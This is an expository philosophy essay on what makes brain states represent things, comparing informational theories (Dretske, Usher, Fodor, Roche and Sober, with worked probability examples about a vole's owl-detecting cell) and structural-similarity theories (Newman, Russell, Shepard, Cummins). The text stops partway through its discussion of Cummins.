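# Information, shared structure and what mental states represent

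## What a theory of mental representation has to explain

A mental representation is a state of a mind or brain that is about something, such as a belief about the weather, the sight of an approaching cab, or a memory of a street. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, which in this sense has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. Modern discussion of it goes back to Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that direction towards an object sets mental phenomena apart. Psychologists and neuroscientists now rely on the idea constantly. For instance, they explain how a rat returns to a place where it once found food by supposing that cells in its brain stand for places around it. Yet they have no agreed account of what makes an inner state stand for one thing rather than another, or for anything at all. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, ranks the insight that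 thinking is the processing of representations among the most important discoveries of the twentieth century, but admits a gap in its foundations.

A mental state might be about whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire, or about whatever it resembles in structure, as a map resembles a territory. Each idea is probably partly right. But one state carries information about many things and shares its structure with many more. To see why this matters, we need a fairly exact idea of what a theory of representation is for.

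### A mistaken belief about milk

Suppose a woman believes there is milk in the fridge, but her flatmate finished it at breakfast. She puts the kettle on, opens the fridge and finds no milk.

Something in her brain sent her to the fridge, perhaps a pattern of neural firing or a lasting change in the connections between cells. This is the *vehicle* of her belief, the physical state or process that does the representing. A vehicle has a location and a chemistry, and it causes other physical states. Egan adds in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that if a representation plays any causal part in a cognitive process, it does so through its vehicle.

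The *content* of the belief is what the vehicle represents as being the case, here that there is milk in the fridge. Content sets a condition that the world may or may not meet. Very different vehicles can have the same content. A note on the kitchen door reading "there is milk in the fridge" has the same content as the woman's belief, but its vehicle is ink.

She is also applying the belief to something, the fridge as it is this morning. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, calls this the *target*, and his example shows why it needs a separate name. A chess program stores each position as a grid, with an entry for every square. To assess a possible move, one of its subroutines looks ahead along a short series of moves and needs a grid of the position they would lead to. Suppose it constructs a grid of some other position, which happens to be a stalemate, and the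 program then rejects the move. The grid represents the stalemate position exactly, so the mistake lies in using it where the program needed a grid of a different position.

*Misrepresentation*, on this account, is a mismatch between content and target. Cummins writes that "error lives in the gap between target and content", and there can be a gap only if different facts determine the two. He takes the target to depend on function. If a chess program has a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, any grid the program stores there has the current position as its target, whether or not the grid is accurate. What the grid represents needs a separate explanation. Many philosophers don't use the word "target" and ask only whether the world meets the condition set by the content. Leaving out the target makes little difference in the milk example, but it matters a good deal for maps and other structures.

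### Three demands

Most things, such as pebbles in a river, are not about anything, but some activity in the visual areas of the brain probably is about something. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, calls the problem of telling such cases apart the status question. Many cases are unclear, and cognitive scientists disagree about whether the alarm calls of vervet monkeys or chemical signals among bacteria represent anything. The number of rings in a tree tracks its age, and a forester can use them to work it out, but nothing in the tree uses them. A theory of representation has to explain why some brain states represent something without implying that pebbles do too.

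A theory must also explain why the state represents one thing rather than another. Why is her belief about milk, and not about white liquid, a carton, or something to put in tea? When the facts that a theory cites are compatible with several contents, philosophers speak of *indeterminacy of content*. The same problem arises in the laboratory. Neuroscientists classically describe certain cells in the primary visual cortex as edge detectors, because the cells respond where a brighter patch meets a darker one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of visual texture. Psychologists also argue over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour. As Shea observes, people in such disputes may agree on everything the organism responds to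 and does, and still disagree about what it represents.

Finally, a theory has to allow for states that are wrong, since we posit representations partly to explain error. If a man thinks it is a quarter of an hour earlier than it is and reaches the platform nearly a quarter of an hour after his train has gone, his mistaken belief explains both why he missed it and by how much. But error is surprisingly hard to allow for. Smoke means fire in the sense that, given the right background conditions, where there is smoke there is fire. If there turns out to be no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts Colleen's measles spots, which in this sense cannot be false, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which can be false, as thoughts can.

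A theory of mental representation can explain determinacy only if it can also explain error, and vice versa. Martínez illustrates this with a toy theory, which nobody has held, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall causes a certain state in an observer, and so does a white wall under a hidden red bulb. On this theory the state represents "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", which is true on both occasions, so the observer never makes a mistake. This is called the *disjunction problem* because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or". The woman at the fridge would also have made no mistake if her state represented that there is milk or that the flatmate has just finished it. Egan makes the general point that unless a theory assigns a state a definite condition, it gives no basis for holding that the state sometimes occurs when that condition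 is not met.

### Why naturalists want an answer in non-mental terms

Some things have meaning because people give it to them. A red octagon at a junction means "stop" by convention, and a word means roughly what its speakers take it to mean. Such meaning is *derived*. But if words get their meaning from thoughts, thoughts cannot all get theirs from further thoughts, because that would lead to an endless regress. Some states must therefore have underived meaning, and a theory of mental representation is an attempt to explain how that is possible.

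Naturalists want the explanation to use only terms from the natural sciences, or other terms that don't presuppose meaning, such as cause, probability, structure or biological function. This is called *naturalizing* content. One motive is the view that aboutness isn't a basic feature of the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it unlikely that aboutness would ever be among the basic properties in physics, and concluded in 1987, in a line that Egan quotes, "If aboutness is real, it must be something else."

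Cummins admits he is not strict about what exists, since he also finds numbers and sets unavoidable, but his reason for not defining representation in terms of thought or rationality does not depend on such strictness. Cognitive science explains thinking, believing and reasoning by appeal to representations, so a definition of that kind would make its explanations circular. This seems a better argument than one about what exists, because even someone who accepts irreducible minds has reason to want explanations that do not presuppose what they explain. It also persuades people who otherwise doubt the project. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, denies that any special relation ties a mental state to its object, but still holds that sciences that aspire to be a foundation for the study of mind should not presuppose meaning.

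None of this proves that a naturalistic answer exists. Only conscious experience may be able to account for aboutness, as Shea allows, although he would regard that as explaining one mystery by another. He treats naturalism as a bet that theorists can assess only by trying to build a naturalistic theory.

### Information and shared structure

A theory can use probability to explain representation without presupposing it. An event carries *statistical information* about another when its occurrence makes the other more or less likely. Smoke at the windows, for example, raises the probability of a fire inside. The first event need not cause the second, and the change in probability need not be large. Baker and colleagues report that the least demanding use of the word "representation" among scientists requires only statistical information, so that a person's heart rate represents how excited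 she is. But such information is too abundant to settle what a mental state represents. Shea notes that a belief that there is milk in the fridge is rather strong evidence that the believer has been thinking about food, and weaker evidence that there is any milk. Yet the belief is about the milk, not her thoughts.

Structure is the other material, and here everyday talk of "mirroring" or "copying" is too loose to be of use. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gave a precise definition in the course of criticising Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that people know the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions and nothing else about it. Take a set of objects *A* and a relation *R* that holds between some of them, and a second set *B* with a relation *S*. The two systems have the same structure if one can pair off the members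 of *A* and *B*, one to one, so that *R* holds between two members of *A* exactly when *S* holds between their partners in *B*. If *f* is the function that takes each member of *A* to its partner, the condition is that, for every *x* and *y* in *A*,

*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

Such a pairing is an *isomorphism*.

Newman's illustration is a collection of people, some of whom know one another. A map of them has a dot for each person and a line between two dots whenever those two people are acquainted. He describes a society of four in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while A and C are strangers, and so are B and D. Four dots on a circle, with lines between neighbours, map this society. Of the six pairs of people, the four acquainted pairs correspond to pairs of dots joined by a line, and the two pairs of strangers correspond to pairs of dots with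 no line between them.

The dots do not look like people, and the lines of ink resemble knowing someone only in that they hold between the right pairs. Newman points out that two systems can share a structure even if their objects and relations differ in quality, because structure depends only on which objects stand in the relation, not on what the relation is. This makes shared structure attractive to anyone who hopes to find representations in the brain. Nerve cells can share a structure with streets without looking like them, so long as some relation among the cells holds wherever some relation among the streets does.

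The definition always concerns a set together with a relation. Newman thought it meaningless to speak of the structure of a bare collection, such as a scatter of dots with no lines, and he saw that if we can choose any relation, we can find any structure in any collection of the right size.

A looser kind of match is often enough. Suppose a mapmaker draws A twice and joins both dots to B's and D's, but not to each other. There are now five dots for four people, so no one-to-one pairing is possible. Yet two dots are still joined exactly when the people they stand for know each other, provided that nobody counts as his own acquaintance. A structure-preserving mapping that may send several objects to one in this way is a *homomorphism*. Every isomorphism is a homomorphism, but not the other way round, so homomorphism is the easier condition to satisfy. Shea adopts it because a brain may well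 have two vehicles for one thing. Mathematicians often relax the condition further and require only that the relation carry over in one direction, from the map to the people.

The distinction between content and target is needed to explain error. If the mapmaker forgets the line between C and D, the drawing no longer matches the four friends, but it perfectly matches another possible society in which C and D have never met. If the drawing's content were simply whatever it matched, it would be a true map of that society and never a false map of this one. For the drawing to count as a mistake, some further fact must tie it to these four people, and a theory that appeals to structure has to base that tie on something other than the match.

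### Abstract machines

Matching also matters to theories of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* states the computational theory of cognition as the view that the computations cognitive systems perform causally explain their behaviour. The simplest model of a computing machine is the *finite-state automaton*, which David Chalmers describes in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) as a set of formal states with rules for moving from one to another. A traffic light, for example, is an automaton without inputs that changes from red to green, green to amber, and amber to red. A turnstile is an automaton with inputs, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again.

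The automaton is abstract. It consists of the states and the rules, and it is the same automaton whether lamps, gears or nerve cells realize them, much as Newman's structure is the same whether its elements are dots or people. A physical system that performs the computation *implements* the automaton. This means at least that we can match its physical states with the formal ones so that the system moves between them as the rules require.

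### What a match leaves open

Dennis Stampe, an early advocate of causal theories of content, raised a simple version of the difficulty in 1977 with a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy. Stampe concluded that the photograph is of whichever twin played the right part in producing it.

Shared structure allows confusion on a larger scale, because the things that match need not look alike. Newman's four dots match the four acquaintances, but they match four towns on a ring road equally well, with a line for each stretch between neighbours, and also the four seasons, with a line wherever one season passes into the next. Four groups of brain cells, with neighbouring groups exciting each other, would match all three just as well. If brain states match a structure in the world, what makes them represent that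 structure and not one of the others they also match?

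## The view that to represent is to carry information

Stampe held that a photograph shows whichever twin helped to produce it. Brain states also depend on what goes on around the animal, and perhaps a brain state represents whatever it depends on. Such dependence is common in nature and needs no mind to create it. Tree rings would carry information about a tree's age, and smoke about a fire, even in a forest that nobody ever entered.

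The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of mind on this observation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In his summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he argued against the view, held by many cognitive scientists, that minds impose information on events with no meaning of their own. He said that a theory of mind should explain the ability to interpret, which it cannot do if it begins with interpreters. Dretske held that information was in the world before any minds were, and called it "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured".

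Information is also selective in much the way that thought is. Someone can believe that a ball is round without believing that it is plastic, even if every ball she meets is both. Dretske pointed out that if the balls are all plastic only by accident, a neural state may depend by law on a ball's roundness and not on its material. It then carries the information that the ball is round but not that it is plastic. Coincidence is not enough, so if two telephones always happened to ring together, neither ring would carry information about the caller on the other line.

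The view also fits laboratory practice. Since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments of 1959, many neuroscientists have worked out what a cell in early vision represents by finding the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly. Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* lists this closeness to the science as an attraction of the theories it then criticises.

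### An owl, a hawk and a nerve cell

Suppose a biologist records from one cell in a vole's brain and finds that it fires 10 per cent of the time. Owls are nearby 10 per cent of the time and hawks 5 per cent, never both at once. Whenever the cell fires, either an owl is nearby, with probability 0.8, or a hawk is, with probability 0.2. These figures determine the probability of every combination of the cell firing or not with an owl, a hawk or neither being nearby.

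| | Cell fires | Cell silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl nearby | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Hawk nearby | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

We can also use the table to work out how likely each kind of bird is to set off the cell. The probability is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8, for an owl and 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, for a hawk.

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication (1948) measures information in bits. A signal provides one bit about a condition each time it doubles that condition's probability. So the number of bits that the cell's firing provides about a condition *x* is

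log₂ [*P*(*x* | firing) / *P*(*x*)].

Firing raises the probability of an owl from 0.1 to 0.8, which is three doublings, or 3 bits. It raises the probability of a hawk from 0.05 to 0.2, which is 2 bits. The *mutual information* between the birds and the cell is the average of this score over every combination of bird and cell state, weighted by how often each combination occurs. Here it is about 0.35 bits. Roche and Sober note in *Disjunction and Distality* that some writers also use the term for the score of a single combination, whereas information theorists use it only for the average.

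The amount of information does not tell us what the information is about. Suppose another vole lives where hawks are nearby 10 per cent of the time and owls 5 per cent, and its cell responds to hawks exactly as the first vole's responds to owls. The table for this vole is the same except that two row labels have changed places, so the mutual information is again 0.35 bits. The general result is easy to prove. The mutual information between two sets of states *X* and *Y* is

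*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs. Let *g* be a one-to-one relabelling of the states in *X*, so that *g*(*x*) occurs exactly when *x* does. Then *P*(*g*(*x*), *y*) = *P*(*x*, *y*) and *P*(*g*(*x*)) = *P*(*x*). Every term keeps its value, and so does the sum. Relabelling the states of the cell makes no difference either. A cell that fell silent exactly when the first one fired would carry just as much information about the birds.

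None of this would have troubled Dretske, who made a similar point. We can average the amounts of information in two messages, such as the news that a man's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married, but we can't average what the messages convey.

### Dretske's demand for certainty

To capture what a particular signal conveys, Dretske gave a definition of his own. If we leave aside what the receiver already knows, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

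*P*(*s* is *F* | *r*) = 1, although *P*(*s* is *F*) is less than 1.

A petrol gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. Prior knowledge can add to the information a signal carries. For a chess player, the news that a knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on another only if the player knows that other pieces occupy the rest of the squares it could have reached.

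Dretske argued that letting a signal carry information without making it certain would have odd results. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough. A signal that made it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is heavy would carry both pieces of information, but it might not carry the information that the ball is red and heavy, since the probability of both could be only about 0.83. Information could also be lost along a chain even if each link carried it. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may still make A only 0.83 probable. This would violate Dretske's *xerox principle*, which says that whatever carries the information that B also carries any information that B carries. He also wanted information to be good enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

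Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought Dretske was wrong to demand certainty, but that this mistake was not fatal to his general plan. The practical objection is that it is hard to find a state in nature that guarantees another, so if certainty were required, very little would carry information.

Requiring a probability of 1 also causes a problem in the vole case. When the cell fires, the probability that an owl is nearby is only 0.8, so firing does not carry the information that an owl is nearby, nor that a hawk is. But the probability that there is an owl or a hawk rises from 0.15 to 1, so firing does carry the information "owl or hawk". If the cell represents what it carries information about, its representation is accurate even when a hawk triggers it. This is the disjunction problem, and the definition makes it unavoidable. Anything that ever triggers the cell brings the probability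 of the other causes below 1, so it has to be included in the disjunction.

Dretske accepted that false information is not information, just as a decoy duck is not a duck. He therefore needed something else to turn information into content that can be false.

### Learning and function

In the 1981 book he used learning to explain how a belief can be false. While an animal is learning, a structure in its brain acquires the role of carrying a certain kind of information, and that information is the structure's content. If the structure later fails in that role, the animal has a false belief. Suppose the young vole learns in a season when only owls are about, so that the firing of its cell carries the information that an owl is nearby. If hawks arrive afterwards and set the cell off, the vole is mistaken.

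The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Jerry Fodor's objections. Nothing marks the day when learning stops, and the training does not single out owls anyway. If a hawk had flown over on the last day, the vole's cell would have fired, so we could equally well say that the vole learned to detect owls or hawks and happened to meet only owls. If a pupil has a teacher, we might answer that the teacher meant the pupil to learn about owls, but then the theory relies on the content of the teacher's thoughts. It is hard to see how Dretske could dismiss what would have happened as irrelevant, since on his own account a thermometer carries information about its room because it would not give its present reading unless the room were at that temperature.

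In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske put more weight on what an inner state does. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, illustrates this account with a person who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. A unit in this person's mind responds to both animals, so it indicates "cow or horse". Suppose the unit comes to control whether the person fetches a milking stool, because fetching one has worked with cows but not with horses. The unit then has this control because it responds to cows, and Dretske concludes that it has acquired the function of indicating cows. The next time a horse activates it, it misrepresents the horse as a cow. By the same reasoning, if the vole has learned a way of hiding that works against owls but not hawks, its cell represents owls.

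Dretske also wanted to show that content makes a difference to behaviour. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing plays no part in that. Likewise, the unit's physical state sends the person across the barn. But what the unit indicates explains why it is connected to fetching a stool rather than a saddle.

This account rules out the hawk and the horse, but it makes representing more than just carrying information, because the success of the animal's behaviour determines the content. Whether success narrows the content enough is a question for function-based theories.

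### Comparing the candidates

A different repair uses only probabilities and causes, but gives up the demand for certainty. Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even if something else caused it on a particular occasion. Eliasmith's (2005) similar "statistical dependence hypothesis" holds that a neural response refers to the set of causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence.

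On the figures for the vole, the owl scores 3 bits and the hawk 2, so the cell represents owls and misrepresents whenever a hawk sets it off. "Owl or hawk" scores only 2.7 bits, because it was more probable before the cell fired. By Bayes's theorem, the score of *x* also equals log₂ [*P*(firing | *x*) / *P*(firing)], so the highest score goes to whatever sets the cell off most reliably. Owls set it off with probability 0.8 and hawks with probability 0.4. The probability for "owl or hawk" is an average of these, weighted by how common the birds are, and comes to about 0.67. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so adding an alternative never scores higher than the best candidate alone.

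The theory even allows most uses of a representation to be mistaken. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, mentions a vulnerable animal that gives many false alarms. Suppose that predators are nearby 1 per cent of the time, and that an alarm cell fires with probability 0.9 when there is a predator and 0.1 when there is not. Eleven in twelve alarms are then false. But predators still set the cell off most reliably, so it represents predators. Usher sees such errors as part of the normal working of a noisy brain, not as a malfunction.

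He also thinks that what a cell does now matters more than its history in determining what it represents. He cites experiments in which, as he describes them, cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys first responded to cats and then, when the task changed, to animals with long legs. On his theory, the cells now represent long-legged animals. If content depended on what they had responded to for longest, they would probably still represent cats.

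Usher compares inner states as well as causes. Perhaps nothing sets off a mammal-detecting cell more reliably than dogs do. Even so, the cell does not represent dogs if some other cell, when it fires, makes it more probable that there is a dog. Artiga and Sebastián combine the two comparisons. On their version, a state *R* represents *S* if and only if

*P*(*R* | *S*) > *P*(*R* | *S*′) for every other candidate *S*′, and

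*P*(*S* | *R*) > *P*(*S* | *R*′) for every other inner state *R*′.

### Mimics and duplicates

They object that theories of this kind exclude some kinds of error, mishandle ambiguous and duplicate representations, assign contents too close to the brain, and do not explain why anything represents at all.

Their example of an error that the view rules out involves a mimic. The drone fly is harmless, but predators leave it alone because it looks like a honeybee. If the likeness is good enough, drone flies will set off a predator's bee-detecting state as reliably as bees do. They might even do so more reliably, since bees could benefit from evolving away from an appearance that so many harmless insects share. In either case, the comparison between causes implies that the state does not represent bees. Yet unless it represents something like bees, or danger, it is hard to explain why the predator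 passes up an easy meal.

Some philosophers might accept the result. In 1999 Rupert proposed that a mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind that causes it most efficiently, and he seemed ready to accept a similar verdict about females that respond more to males of another species. Artiga and Sebastián answer that it would then be hard to explain why the females have such a mechanism at all. Another reply is that predators represent bee-looking things, whether bees or flies. This is fairly plausible for a simple animal, but people can certainly think about bees, and they might live where drone flies outnumber bees and fool them most of the time.

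Artiga and Sebastián also object that content would depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal represents. This seems the weaker part of their case. Killing bees does not change how reliably a bee, when present, sets off the state. It could affect only the comparison between inner states.

The objection about ambiguity starts from metamers, lights that contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look alike because they have the same effect on the eye's three types of cone. A brain state that either of two metamers produces should represent both. But if one produces it slightly more reliably, then on this view the state represents only that one. The converse difficulty arises when two states represent the same thing. A network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex may both represent the path of an object as it passes behind a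 screen. Yet if one network makes a given path even slightly more probable than the other does, only that network represents it on this view. Similarly, if the vole had a second cell whose firing made an owl 0.81 probable, the first would no longer represent owls.

Rupert suggested that several causes may share the content if their success rates are roughly equal and well above the rest. This makes both lights part of the content, but it also includes the drone fly alongside the bee, and so confuses a state that has two contents with one that is often wrong. Duplicates are easier to handle. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, allow that Usher may have meant his two comparisons as separate ways of fixing two kinds of content. If we keep only the comparison between causes, both networks can represent the same path. But a mammal-detecting cell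 would then represent dogs if dogs happened to set it off best.

### The nearer cause

The most serious difficulty for statistical theories is distance, or *distality*. The owl affects the vole's cell through a pattern of light on the retina. Suppose that the pattern is present exactly when the cell fires. Firing then raises the pattern's probability from 0.1 to 1, which gives the pattern a score of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, compared with 3 for the owl. No cause could score higher, because none can make the cell fire with a probability above 1. So on a statistical theory the cell represents the retinal pattern rather than the owl.

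Artiga and Sebastián make the same point about the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that scientists usually take to represent faces. Cells there will normally depend more closely on activity at an earlier stage of the visual system than on faces, so on this view they would represent other brain cells.

Roche and Sober proved that this happens quite generally. They assume that each event in a chain of causes makes the later ones more probable. They also assume that once we know whether the pattern is present, learning about the owl makes no further difference to the probability of firing. Then

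*P*(firing | owl) = *P*(pattern | owl) × *P*(firing | pattern) + *P*(no pattern | owl) × *P*(firing | no pattern).

This too is a weighted average, and it is smaller than *P*(firing | pattern) as long as owls sometimes fail to produce the pattern. For the vole, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, whereas *P*(firing | pattern) is 1.

They then examined eight ways of deriving content from probabilities, two of which turned out to be equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. Some can avoid the content "owl or hawk" and some can avoid the retinal pattern, but none can avoid both. For instance, suppose a cell represents whatever is most probable when it fires. If owls produce many different patterns on the retina, an owl may be more probable than any one of them. But "one or another of these patterns" may be more probable than an owl, and "owl or hawk" certainly is.

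One odd-looking measure passed both tests. It is the square of the condition's probability given the firing, minus the square of its prior probability. Roche and Sober did not recommend it, since it fails whenever both alternatives make firing more probable, as owls and hawks do. For the vole's cell it gives 0.63 for the owl, 0.98 for "owl or hawk" and 0.99 for the retinal pattern. They compare the search for a better measure to a research programme in biology, which scientists would not abandon after a few failures. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but their tests were deliberately very weak, and they regard passing them as only a minor success.

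Artiga and Sebastián report that Eliasmith answers the problem by holding that a state cannot refer to anything whose statistical link with it results from a computation inside the brain. They object that many philosophers define computation in terms of representation, so we would have to know what represents what before we could apply the restriction. They add that it fails to exclude light outside the eye, and wrongly excludes cases where the brain does represent its own states, as when people think about their own thoughts. They argue that statistics alone cannot distinguish a state that represents another mental state from one that is regularly caused by another mental state but represents something external. If inner causes can be contents, a thought about an owl may turn out to be about an earlier brain state, but if they cannot, thoughts about thoughts are impossible.

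A statistical theory also depends on which candidates we allow. Suppose the only owls that fail to trigger the cell are those in poor light. Then "owl in good light" also scores 3.3 bits, and so does any narrower description of owls that always trigger the cell. Sebastián and Artiga set aside the question of why some properties are candidates and others are not, saying that every naturalistic theory faces it. But the question is especially pressing when the content is simply the candidate with the highest score.

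### Fodor's dependence between laws

Fodor, who made the disjunction problem famous in 1984, looked instead at how causal laws depend on one another. Both owls and hawks set off the vole's cell, but perhaps hawks do so only because owls do. If owls lost their power to set it off, hawks would lose it too, but if the vole's eyesight improved and hawks no longer set it off, owls still would. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. On his theory, a state means *X* if it is a law that *X*s cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because *X*s do, and not the other way round.

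Fodor's theory requires that breaking the basic law would break the others at the same instant. If a historical dependence were enough, the theory would wrongly imply that salivation means food, since a bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so earlier.

The theory also deals with cases that involve no mistake. Someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of a dog, and we still need to explain why her thought is not about the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives this example as evidence that the disjunction problem is not simply the problem of false belief. Fodor can answer that the question causes thoughts of dogs only because dogs cause them.

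Fodor has more trouble with the retinal pattern that owls produce. If the pattern stopped setting off the cell, owls would stop setting it off too. But if owls came to look different and no longer produced the pattern, the pattern would still set off the cell. So the owl's power to set off the cell depends on the pattern's and not the reverse, and by Fodor's conditions the cell means the pattern. Real animals detect owls through many sights and sounds, which raises a different problem. Breaking the cell's link with any one of these leaves its link with owls intact, and its link with owls can break while each of the others remains. Then no law underlies the others, and the cell means nothing. Fodor's conditions also have trouble with things people cannot tell apart. People once took both jadeite and nephrite for jade and could not distinguish them, so neither mineral's power to prompt the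 thought of jade was more basic than the other's.

Several critics have argued that the theory presupposes what it should explain. It says that a hawk's power to set off the cell depends on an owl's, but the firing of a cell is a physical event, and we would expect many things to be able to cause it independently, including an electrode. A natural explanation of the dependence is that the cell means owl and the vole mistakes the hawk for an owl. Fodor can't use this explanation, because he has to explain the meaning by the dependence.

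His definition is not itself circular, since it mentions only causes and laws. The worry is that, without some appeal to meaning, there is little reason to expect brain states to satisfy it. In simple cases there might be a reason. Suppose the cell fires when a shape is sufficiently owl-like, and hawks are less owl-like than owls. If the threshold rose a little, hawks would stop setting the cell off but owls would not. If it rose far enough to exclude owls, it would exclude hawks too. The link with hawks therefore depends on the link with owls, but not the reverse, and we have not mentioned meaning. But this works only if the link with owls would break through a change of threshold, and it does not solve the problem about the retina.

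### Why anything represents at all

Artiga and Sebastián object that even if one of these theories did select the owl, it would explain which content a representation has but not why the state is a representation. This objection raises what Martínez calls the status question. It concerns the feature that made information look promising, which is that things such as tree rings carry it without a reader. Anything else that has causes and effects also carries information in this way.

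Artiga and Sebastián consider the reply that informational theorists have not yet addressed why some things represent and others do not. They doubt that further work with the same tools would help, because a relation that holds nearly everywhere cannot distinguish the two. Isaac (2018) recently tried to derive content and error from Shannon's theory, but assumes an answer to this question in order to explain which content things bear.

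Rupert takes no stand on whether tree rings represent, but asks what makes something a *mental* representation. He thinks it must help to explain intelligent behaviour as part of a cognitive system, partly through its sensitivity to what it represents. Its role must also depend on distinctively cognitive processes, such as the error correction by which artificial neural networks learn. Tree rings would not qualify, but the vole's cell would if it guided the vole's escape from owls and had come to do so through this kind of learning. This is a sensible answer, but Rupert largely concedes the objection by giving it, because the difference between the cell and the tree rings now lies in what the vole does with the information.

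## The view that to represent is to share structure

A cell that fires when an owl is near may be all a vole needs to hide at the right moment. Finding a new way home when something blocks the usual path is harder, because the vole has to work out how places it cannot see or smell lie relative to one another. A cell that responds to one kind of thing helps little with that. Many philosophers and psychologists have concluded that the brain must contain something more like a map, whose parts are related to one another as things in the world are.

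### Relations without resemblance

Bertrand Russell gave this idea a modern form in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the book that prompted Newman's paper. He thought that perceptions are effects of events outside the perceiver, and that we have no reason to suppose the events are like the perceptions in quality. For example, nothing in the physics of light resembles the look of red. But Russell assumed that different perceptions have different causes, so a woman who sees two patches as different in colour can infer that the light from them differs. If she sees a row of patches as a series from red through orange to yellow, she can infer that their causes also form a series. She learns how the causes are related but not what they are like in themselves. Russell held that a blind man could know the whole of physics, because he misses only how light looks.

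Newman objected that knowledge of structure alone amounts to almost nothing, but the idea was still useful in psychology. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman wrote that the inner state that represents a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the state that represents a rectangle than to the one that represents a green flash. They called this kind of match, between relations among objects and relations among inner states, a *second-order isomorphism*. To look for one, they asked people to compare the shapes of 15 American states, which make 105 pairs. In one condition people saw the outlines, and in the other they saw only the names and had to remember or imagine the shapes. The two sets of judgments hardly differed, and both reflected features of the outlines that the experimenters could identify.

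Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, did something similar with whole scenes. They had 63 people arrange 100 photographs on a screen, placing similar ones closer together, and do the same with captions describing the photographs. The distances gave a dissimilarity for each of the 4,950 pairs. Averaged over people, the photograph and caption judgments had a rank correlation of 0.781, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between individuals was only 0.161, so the shared pattern is much clearer in the group average than between individuals. Both sets of judgments also predicted patterns of brain activity in eight other people looking at the photographs, with correlations that peaked at 0.363 for the photographs and 0.353 for the captions.

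These results are good evidence that people's inner states preserve relations among the things they represent, even when people are given words instead of pictures. They are weaker evidence that the states represent things because they preserve these relations. Suppose a person's idea of Colorado were about Colorado only because of how she learned the name. She would still make the same judgments if she remembered the shapes well.

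### Reasoning with a map

A better reason to think that structure matters to representation is that it lets people find things out. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, follows the philosopher Chris Swoyer in calling a map or scale model a *surrogate*, something we can reason about in place of the thing itself. According to Swoyer's 1991 account, shared structure is what allows us to draw conclusions about the surrogate and apply them to what it represents.

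Suppose a town has five junctions, at the station, market, hospital, bridge and park, and streets join them in a ring in that order. An isomorphic map of the town has one dot for each junction, and a line between two dots if and only if a street joins the corresponding junctions.

A woman at the station wants to walk to the hospital, but the way through the market is closed. She puts her thumb over the market's dot on her map and looks for another route. The remaining lines run from the station to the park, from the park to the bridge, and from the bridge to the hospital. She concludes that she can get there along three streets, and that no shorter route is open. She has learned this from the map, though she has never walked along some of the streets.

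Someone planning a route on a street map relies on the match between map and town in two ways. Every line on the map corresponds to a street, so a route on the map is a route in the town. Every street also has a line, so if the map has no shorter route, neither does the town. A map that left out some streets but added none would support only the first conclusion, and one that showed every street plus a few imaginary ones would support only the second. A partial match is therefore still useful if the user knows which inferences it supports.

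The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out several actions, choose the best, and react to situations before they arise. His example of a model was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but works in the same way in certain respects. A model of this kind could guide planning, which often concerns things that cannot yet affect the brain, such as tomorrow's journey.

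### Cummins on content and error

On the simplest theory of this kind, a representation's content is its structure. Cummins held in 1996 that a representation is isomorphic to what it represents, and that isomorphism is enough. Ruth Millikan points out in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* that, on this theory, a representation equally represents everything that has its structure.

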